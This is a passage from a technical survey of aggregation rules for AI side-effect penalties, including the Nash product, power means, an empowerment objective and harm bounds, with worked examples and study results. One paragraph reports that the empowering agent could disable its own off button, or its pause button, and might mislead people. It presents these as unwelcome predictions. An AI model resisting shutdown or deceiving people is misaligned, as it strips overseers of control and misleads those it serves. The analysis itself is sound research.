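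Mandal and Gan also prove a lower bound on the regret of an agent that has to learn how its environment works. Over T runs of H steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions, the regret for the Nash product is at least proportional to n × (H/2)^n × √(SAT), which grows exponentially with the number of people, n. For the minimum, their algorithm's regret is roughly H²S√(AT), however many people there are.

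The proof of the lower bound uses an example in which one hidden action slightly improves the chance of reaching a state that rewards everybody. A learner who misses it loses a little of each person's value, and the product compounds the losses. But much of the bound's exponential growth only reflects the size of the product. With n = 10 people and H = 20 steps, (H/2)^n is 10 billion, but the product can be as large as 20^10, about 10 trillion. As a share of the largest possible product, the lower bound falls as more people are added. The absolute size still matters for a side-effect penalty, because the agent adds the product to a task reward that doesn't grow with the number of bystanders.

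### When adding and protecting the worst-off agree

In the forum post *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, Garrabrant (2022) offers an argument that doesn't start from axioms. He imagines choosing for a group without knowing which member one will turn out to be. A utilitarian maximizes the average value over everyone they might be, and an egalitarian maximizes the lowest value. Both need to know how people's units compare. If we maximize the average, someone whose values are enormous gets nearly all the resources. If we maximize the minimum, someone who hates everything and whose values are always tiny gets nearly all of them.

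Garrabrant assumes that everyone has a zero, that the chooser knows how likely they are to be each person, that the options include random mixtures, and that some option leaves everyone above zero. He shows that, in some units, the utilitarian and the egalitarian both choose the option with the highest Nash product. The proof rescales each person's values so that everyone gets 1 from that option. Near 1, a small change in a value changes its logarithm by almost the same amount. So if some mixture raised the average above 1, a small step towards it would also raise the average logarithm, and the chosen option would not have had the highest product.

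In the coin example, the fair coin gives Ana and Ben 1 each after rescaling. Changing the odds would leave their total at 2 and put either Ana or Ben below 1.

In a comment, Caspar Oesterheld asked whether the proof also shows that no other choice is both utilitarian and egalitarian in suitable units. Garrabrant replied that his original claim might have been wrong and corrected the post. With three people, many choices can have this property. Only one remains if everyone must also end up with the same rescaled value.

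A more serious weakness is that the proof first finds the choice with the highest product, then picks units that make the sum and the minimum favor the same choice. A utilitarian who has independent reasons to think Ben's points are worth more than Ana's has no reason to accept those units. The result is more useful to a designer who has no such reasons and wants a compromise between the sum and the minimum.

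Other commenters questioned the utilities that go into the product. Anthony DiGiovanni objected that utilitarians usually care about people's welfare, not about satisfying every goal, and doubted that most of them would feel obliged to make paperclips if 99.99% of agents wanted paperclips. Charlie Steiner argued that humans don't have utility functions, and that people can reach an impasse over which model of a person is best. Scale invariance doesn't solve this problem, because two reasonable models of Ben may differ in much more than the unit of his utility.

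### How people judge compromises

None of these arguments depends on whether people find the product's choices fair. *Intuitions of Compromise* tested whether they do by asking online participants in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted their views on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal would give three groups of equal size shorter waits for an appointment, shorter journeys, lower costs or longer lives. For example, one proposal might save the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars on a medical visit, and another might save each group 51 dollars. The first has the larger sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the larger product, 132,651 to 10,201.

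In the main experiment, every benefit was 1, 51 or 101. The sum and the product disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios. The researchers tested 18 of these with each of the four kinds of benefit. Three participants answered each combination, which gave 216 answers for each way of presenting the numbers.

| Presentation | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal |
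|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Numbers and a bar chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |

The bar chart makes the result more convincing because its total area represented the sum, which should have steered people towards the sum if anything. The results for numbers alone are harder to interpret. When the sum and the product agreed on the best proposal, only 56 of 132 answers (42%) matched it, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. With the bar chart, 97 matched. Participants also preferred the product's choices to those of the minimum and of a sum with a deduction for inequality.

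The experiment is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing, but not for scale invariance, because all the groups in a scenario received the same kind of benefit in the same unit, and participants could compare them directly. A test of invariance would have to describe one group's benefit in a different unit, or give one group a much more important benefit than the others, and see whether people changed their minds.

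The researchers also gave every group a benefit of at least 1, because their formula for the product doesn't work below that level. The experiment therefore includes no losses or ruined bystanders, which a side-effect penalty is meant to prevent. People may also apply different standards to a proposal for sharing benefits and a robot's decision about whom to harm.

The choice between the sum and the product matters more often in some datasets than in others. When the researchers applied both rules to three existing collections of moral judgements and dilemmas, the rules disagreed in 0.7%, 1% and 15% of cases.

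## Other ways to protect a bystander close to ruin

A designer who doubts the case for scale invariance doesn't have to use the Nash product. If people's values are comparable, other rules can protect someone close to ruin more strongly.

### Power means

The sum, the Nash product and the minimum all belong to one family, the *power means*. For n people with positive values and an exponent p, the power mean is

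((V₁^p + V₂^p + … + Vₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the power mean is the ordinary average, which ranks outcomes as the sum does. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. *Markets Beyond Nash Welfare for Leontief Utilities* (2018), which credits the economist Atkinson with first proposing the family, describes the exponent as a way to adjust the balance between overall good and equality. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses the same family to cover a range of views about fairness in elections.

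*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) proves that a few standard axioms allow only power means and rules that rank outcomes the same way. Multiplying everybody's values by the same number never changes how a power mean ranks outcomes, but multiplying only Ben's values can, unless p = 0.

When the numbers are values, exponents above 1 favour concentrating them on a few people, so a designer should stay at 1 or below. When the numbers are losses to minimize, the exponent has to be 1 or higher, as *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) also explains. Multiplying losses causes trouble because it amounts to using an exponent of 0. With an exponent of 2, the squares of losses of 5 and 5 add up to 50 and those of 2 and 8 add up to 68, so the even split correctly gets the smaller penalty.

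### A limit on compensation

Negative exponents allow something that the Nash product can't do. With p = −1, the power mean ranks outcomes in the same order as this score:

−(1/V_Ana + 1/V_Ben)

If Ana and Ben both start at 10, the score is −0.2. If Ben falls to 5, his term alone is −0.2. Ana's term is negative however well she does, so no gain to her can make up for Ben falling to 5 or below. The table shows the value Ana would need for each rule to rank the new outcome equal to the starting one.

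| Ben falls from 10 to | Sum | Nash product | Exponent −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| 6 | 14 | 16.7 | 30 |
| 5.5 | 14.5 | 18.2 | 55 |
| 5 | 15 | 20 | no value is enough |
| 1 | 19 | 100 | no value is enough |

The exponent sets how far a bystander can fall before no gain to the other person can make up for the loss. If the two start level, that limit is a quarter of the starting value with an exponent of −½ and 71% with an exponent of −2. At minus infinity, no gain can make up for even the smallest loss.

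The limit depends on where the others start. If Ana starts at 1 and Ben at 10, a large enough gain to Ana can make up for Ben falling to any level above 0.91. The rule stops the agent from ruining Ben to enrich someone already as well off as he is, but it lets Ben lose a great deal to rescue someone much worse off. Many people would accept that distinction, which the sum doesn't capture.

The limit gets weaker in a larger group. Among 100 people who all start at 10, an exponent of −1 sets the limit at 0.1, which is 1% of what each person had. The agent may cut one person to a tenth of their starting value if the other 99 each gain 10%. This is stricter than the Nash product, which requires gains of only 2.4%, but it is still weak protection. To keep the limit at half the starting value, the designer would need an exponent of about −6.6, and a larger group would need a more negative one.

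A negative exponent also raises the task reward needed to justify ruining a bystander. Taking Ben from 10 to a millionth lowers this score by about a million points, compared with 16.1 for the log form. But the steeper score is also more sensitive to estimation errors near zero. If the agent estimates Ben's value as 0.02 when it is really 0.01, the score is wrong by 50 points, compared with 0.69 for the log form. At exactly zero, this score has the same veto as the log form, with the same problems.

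The ranking also depends on the units. In the original units, plan B ranks higher, with −0.32 against plan A's −0.36. If Ben's numbers double, A ranks higher, with −0.236 against B's −0.244.

### What scale invariance rules out

By the theorem about scale-invariant rankings, any such ranking of positive values that is continuous and satisfies strong Pareto must be a weighted product. Under a weighted product, a large enough gain to one person can always make up for another's loss, as long as the person who loses keeps more than zero. For example, if the designer raises Ben's value to the tenth power and leaves Ana's as it is, Ana's value must grow 1,024-fold to make up for halving Ben's.

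Scale invariance conflicts with a limit on how much Ben can lose. Suppose some gain to Ana, such as a doubling, can make up for a 1% loss to Ben. Scale invariance makes the same trade acceptable from any starting point, so the agent can repeat it. After 69 rounds Ben has lost half, and Ana's gains have made up for it. A scale-invariant rule that never lets Ben lose half, whatever Ana gains, must therefore never let him lose 1% or any smaller amount either.

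Ana can't have the same protection as Ben. If she did, a move that lowered her value by 1% and doubled Ben's would make things worse, and so would reversing it, because that would halve Ben's value.

The conflict disappears if the rule may look at more than the outcomes themselves. Suppose the designer divides each person's starting value by their new value and adds up the ratios:

F = −(start_Ana / V_Ana + start_Ben / V_Ben)

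Doubling Ben's numbers also doubles his starting value, so his ratio stays the same and the ranking doesn't depend on units. Compensation is still limited, at half the starting value for two people. The theorem allows this because it covers only rankings that depend solely on the values in the outcomes being compared. A designer can have both properties by accepting a baseline, with the problems of the melting dessert and the delayed plumber, and by treating half of Ana's prospects as equal to half of Ben's. The designer also has to leave out anyone who starts at zero.

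### Measuring power instead of welfare

Another approach is to measure something that is already on the same scale for everyone. An assistant that serves one user can easily reduce what others are able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) used randomly generated gridworlds to test assistants that increase a user's control over what happens. A bystander lost control in between 27% and 96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions.

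The objective that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 counts every person's power. It builds the measure in two steps. A goal is any set of states that someone might want the world to be in. For each goal, the agent uses a model of how people behave to estimate the probability that this person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The result is always between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if the goal is already met. The agent then raises each of these numbers to a power ζ above 1, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

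I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

Here C is the estimate for one goal and I is the person's power in bits. Someone who can reliably choose between two goals has 1 bit, and someone who can reliably choose among eight has 3 bits. The exponent ζ, which Heitzig and Potham suggest setting at 2, gives more weight to reliability. At that setting, someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has 0 bits.

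To combine different people's power, Heitzig and Potham require the result to satisfy several axioms. Two of them concern fairness:

- **Inequality aversion:** moving some power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one improves the total, as long as it doesn't reverse their positions.
- **Limited trade-off:** some reductions in one person's power can't be made up by any increase for another person who started with the same amount.

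The others include anonymity, continuity and a requirement that adding an all-powerful person makes no difference. Together they lead to the formula mentioned earlier:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I)

A larger ξ favours people with little power more strongly. If X = 2^I is the effective number of goals a person can choose between, the sum is Σ X^(−ξ), so P ranks outcomes in the same order as a power mean of X with exponent −ξ. With ξ = 1, this is the same rule as in the example with Ana and Ben.

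The proof narrows the options to positive powers of X, the logarithm of X and negative powers of X. Positive powers and logarithms grow without limit, so a large enough gain for one person would always make up for another's loss, and only negative powers satisfy limited trade-off. The logarithm, which corresponds to the Nash product of the numbers of goals, also fails inequality aversion. If Ana can choose among 2 goals and Ben among 8, the product is 16, the same as if each could choose among 4. Under P with ξ = 1, the even split is better, with a value of 1 bit compared with 0.68 bits for the uneven one.

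This derivation appears to have a gap. It relies on an axiom about what happens when all of a person's estimates shrink by the same factor. That can never happen in Heitzig and Potham's model, because they also require every state to meet at least one goal already, and the estimate for that goal is always 1. Limited trade-off still requires a function with an upper bound, but many functions have one, so the formula is better seen as a sensible choice than as the only possible one.

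Heitzig and Potham also prove how far the rule protects a person's last bit of choice. If everyone starts with 1 bit, no gains to k others can make up for reducing one person to 0, as long as k is at most 2^ξ − 1. With ξ = 1, this protects the person against gains to one other person, but raising two others above 2 bits each is enough to outweigh the loss. Protecting against gains to a million others requires ξ to be about 20. A person with 1.5 bits then gets only a thousandth of the weight of a person with 1 bit, so the agent would care about almost nobody but the least powerful.

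Since power can't fall below 0 bits, a ruined person adds at most 1 to the sum, so the agent never faces the infinite penalties of the log form.

### How the measure makes people comparable

The agent doesn't need to learn what Ana and Ben want or how strongly they want it. It estimates how likely each is to reach each possible goal. Because probabilities mean the same thing for everyone, nobody can dominate the total by having enormous utilities. The rule does treat one bit of Ana's power as equal to one bit of Ben's, but a designer can state this interpersonal comparison openly and check it.

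The comparison depends on how the goals are listed, however. If the designer lists each of Ana's goals twice under slightly different descriptions, her X doubles and she gains 1 bit, just as if the unit of her welfare had changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the way goals are divided up can distort the measure, and suggest counting every possible state as a goal instead. But people then get credit for events they can't influence. With ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, a prisoner who can only watch a long, fixed series of events has about 2.4 bits, slightly more than someone who can choose freely among five goals.

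The measure handles the case of video streaming and dialysis better than the Nash product of narrow values does. Without the dialysis machine, Ben could reach almost no later goals, so he would lose many more bits than Ana would by losing her streaming.

### What an empowering agent would do

Heitzig and Potham's agent has no task of its own. It combines P across future times and possible futures, with extra weight on the bad ones, and favours actions that raise the total. It doesn't always take the highest-scoring action, because the measure may leave out something important about power.

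In small mathematical models, the agent would offer people a manageable number of options, since too many lead to mistakes. If a person gives a wrong order 10% of the time, it would ask for confirmation once before obeying. It would usually split resources evenly and make binding promises so that people could rely on them when planning.

Other predictions are less welcome, because a rule that protects people's control over their lives could give an AI agent a reason to limit their control over it. In most settings the agent would leave its pause button working but disable a button that destroys it, since destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might disable the pause button too if it expected people to pause it often and thought its help was very valuable. It might also mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them reach their goals.

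*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Potham, uses an earlier version of the objective, with ξ set at 1 and a formula chosen for convenience rather than derived. Under this formula, if Ana and Ben can each choose among the same large number of options, taking one option from Ben is acceptable if Ana gains at least two. If she already has twice as many as he does, she has to gain at least five. Where the mathematics requires X to stay above zero, Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a small constant, like the offsets in the doughnut and orchard experiments.

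They also trained an agent in a gridworld where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging evidence for the measure of individual power, but the experiment had only one person, so it did not test the rule for combining the power of several people.

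For an agent that has a task, Heitzig and Potham suggest a constraint on power: the agent helps its user but takes only actions that it doesn't expect to lower total human power in the long run. Because the constraint applies to the total, one bystander can still lose power if others gain enough, up to the limit that ξ sets.

### A bound on each person's harm

A designer can also keep the sum and directly limit how much any one person may lose. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this approach for AI systems that repeatedly choose between two options, such as two patients who need the same kidney. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A person's welfare is their expected utility from the system's choices, minus their expected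 utility if it chose at random.

The system maximizes the weighted sum of everyone's welfare, subject to a minimum for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest three possible minimums. The system could leave nobody worse off than under random choice, or than under a lottery that follows a randomly chosen person's preferences. It could also let each person lose up to a fixed fraction of the most they could gain. The fixed fraction doesn't depend on the units used to measure a person's welfare, although the sum still does.

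They prove that the best policy under these bounds also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum that gives extra weight to the people whose bounds are binding and leaves everyone else's weight unchanged. The extra weights follow from the bounds, so the designer doesn't have to guess them.

Suppose the agent can either do nothing, which leaves Ana and Ben with 10 each, or carry out plan C, which leaves Ana with 30 and Ben with 0. A fair coin toss between the two gives Ana an expected value of 20 and Ben 5. Relative to this baseline, Ana gains 10 and Ben loses 5 under plan C, so the plain sum is higher. If nobody may be worse off than under random choice, the agent can do no better than toss the coin. The theorem gives Ben double weight here, so the two options tie at 30.

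The bound holds in this example, yet Ben is ruined half the time. It applies to averages over many choices, and random choice is a poor baseline when one of the options is to ruin somebody. For a side-effect penalty, the designer should instead measure harm relative to doing nothing and apply the bound to each outcome that matters. With that baseline and no loss allowed, the agent could not take any chance on plan C. Using an average does have an advantage, because a remote risk of ruin lowers Ben's expected value only slightly, so a bound that allows small losses doesn't stop the agent from acting.

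Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a softer rule, in which people accept a loss if society gains enough. Its parameter runs from 0, where nobody accepts any loss, to 1, where only the total counts. Under Plan C, Ben loses 10 and average welfare rises by 5 compared with doing nothing, so the rule allows the plan if the parameter is at least two thirds. Like the Nash product, the rule sets no fixed limit on Ben's loss at those values.

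### Tests on people's choices

The researchers estimated people's preferences from real choices in four areas.

| Area | Data | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | about 400 choices per person between two patients | how much each feature matters |
| Food distribution | 19 people, 45 choices each about who receives donated food | how much each feature matters |
| Model responses | 2,387 people who compared answers from language models | which features are good or bad |
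| Trolley problems | people who each made 100 to 500 choices about whom to save | which features are good or bad |

Their detailed results on harm bounds concern the model responses. Maximizing the sum, the standard way of training models on human feedback, and the lottery over people each left some people worse off than random choice would have. The bounds removed those losses by design, but average welfare fell further as the bounds got tighter. Most of that fall came from binding bounds for a small number of people.

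Wojtowicz and colleagues compared the lottery with the sum in all four areas. In theory, the lottery can lose almost all of the possible welfare if one person cares intensely about something that most others mildly oppose. This pattern did not appear in the data, so the lottery lost only part of the possible welfare. When they modelled people's choices as nearly free of random error, the lottery also spread welfare most evenly.

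These results are weak evidence about bystanders because the study measures the welfare of the people who judged the kidney cases, who are not themselves waiting for a kidney. "Harm" here means that the system often decides against someone's views. The study also assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features, which fits opinions about patients better than it fits ruin, where losing the last of something usually matters more than losing the first.

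### Comparing the approaches

The table includes the Nash product for reference.

| Approach | What must be comparable | Negative values | Close to ruin | What the designer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | proportional changes | not allowed | some gain to others is always enough, except at exactly zero | each person's zero |
| Power mean with a negative exponent | units and zeros | not allowed | below a limit, no gain to others is enough | the exponent and each person's zero |
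| Empowerment objective | bits of power | do not arise | protects the last bit, with a finite penalty | ξ, six other parameters and the list of goals |
| Sum with harm bounds | units, for the sum | allowed | no extra protection above the bound, and no compensation below it | the bound and the baseline |

The bound in the last row is the only method that works directly with the garden, where every value is negative. It is also the simplest to explain to the people affected, because the designer can tell Ben in advance how much he might lose. But just above the bound, a point counts no more for Ben than for Ana, so the agent will push him down to the bound even if Ana gains only slightly more than he loses.

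A designer can fix this by combining a bound with the log form of the Nash product. Suppose the bound is that nobody may fall below half their starting value. This forbids plans A, C and D, however much task reward they earn, because each leaves Ben with less than 5. Plan B is still allowed, since it leaves Ana with 6 and Ben with 6.5. Under the log form, with a caring coefficient of 1 and no discounting, plan B must earn at least 0.94 points more task reward than doing nothing before the agent will choose it. Neither the bound nor the log form depends on anyone's units.
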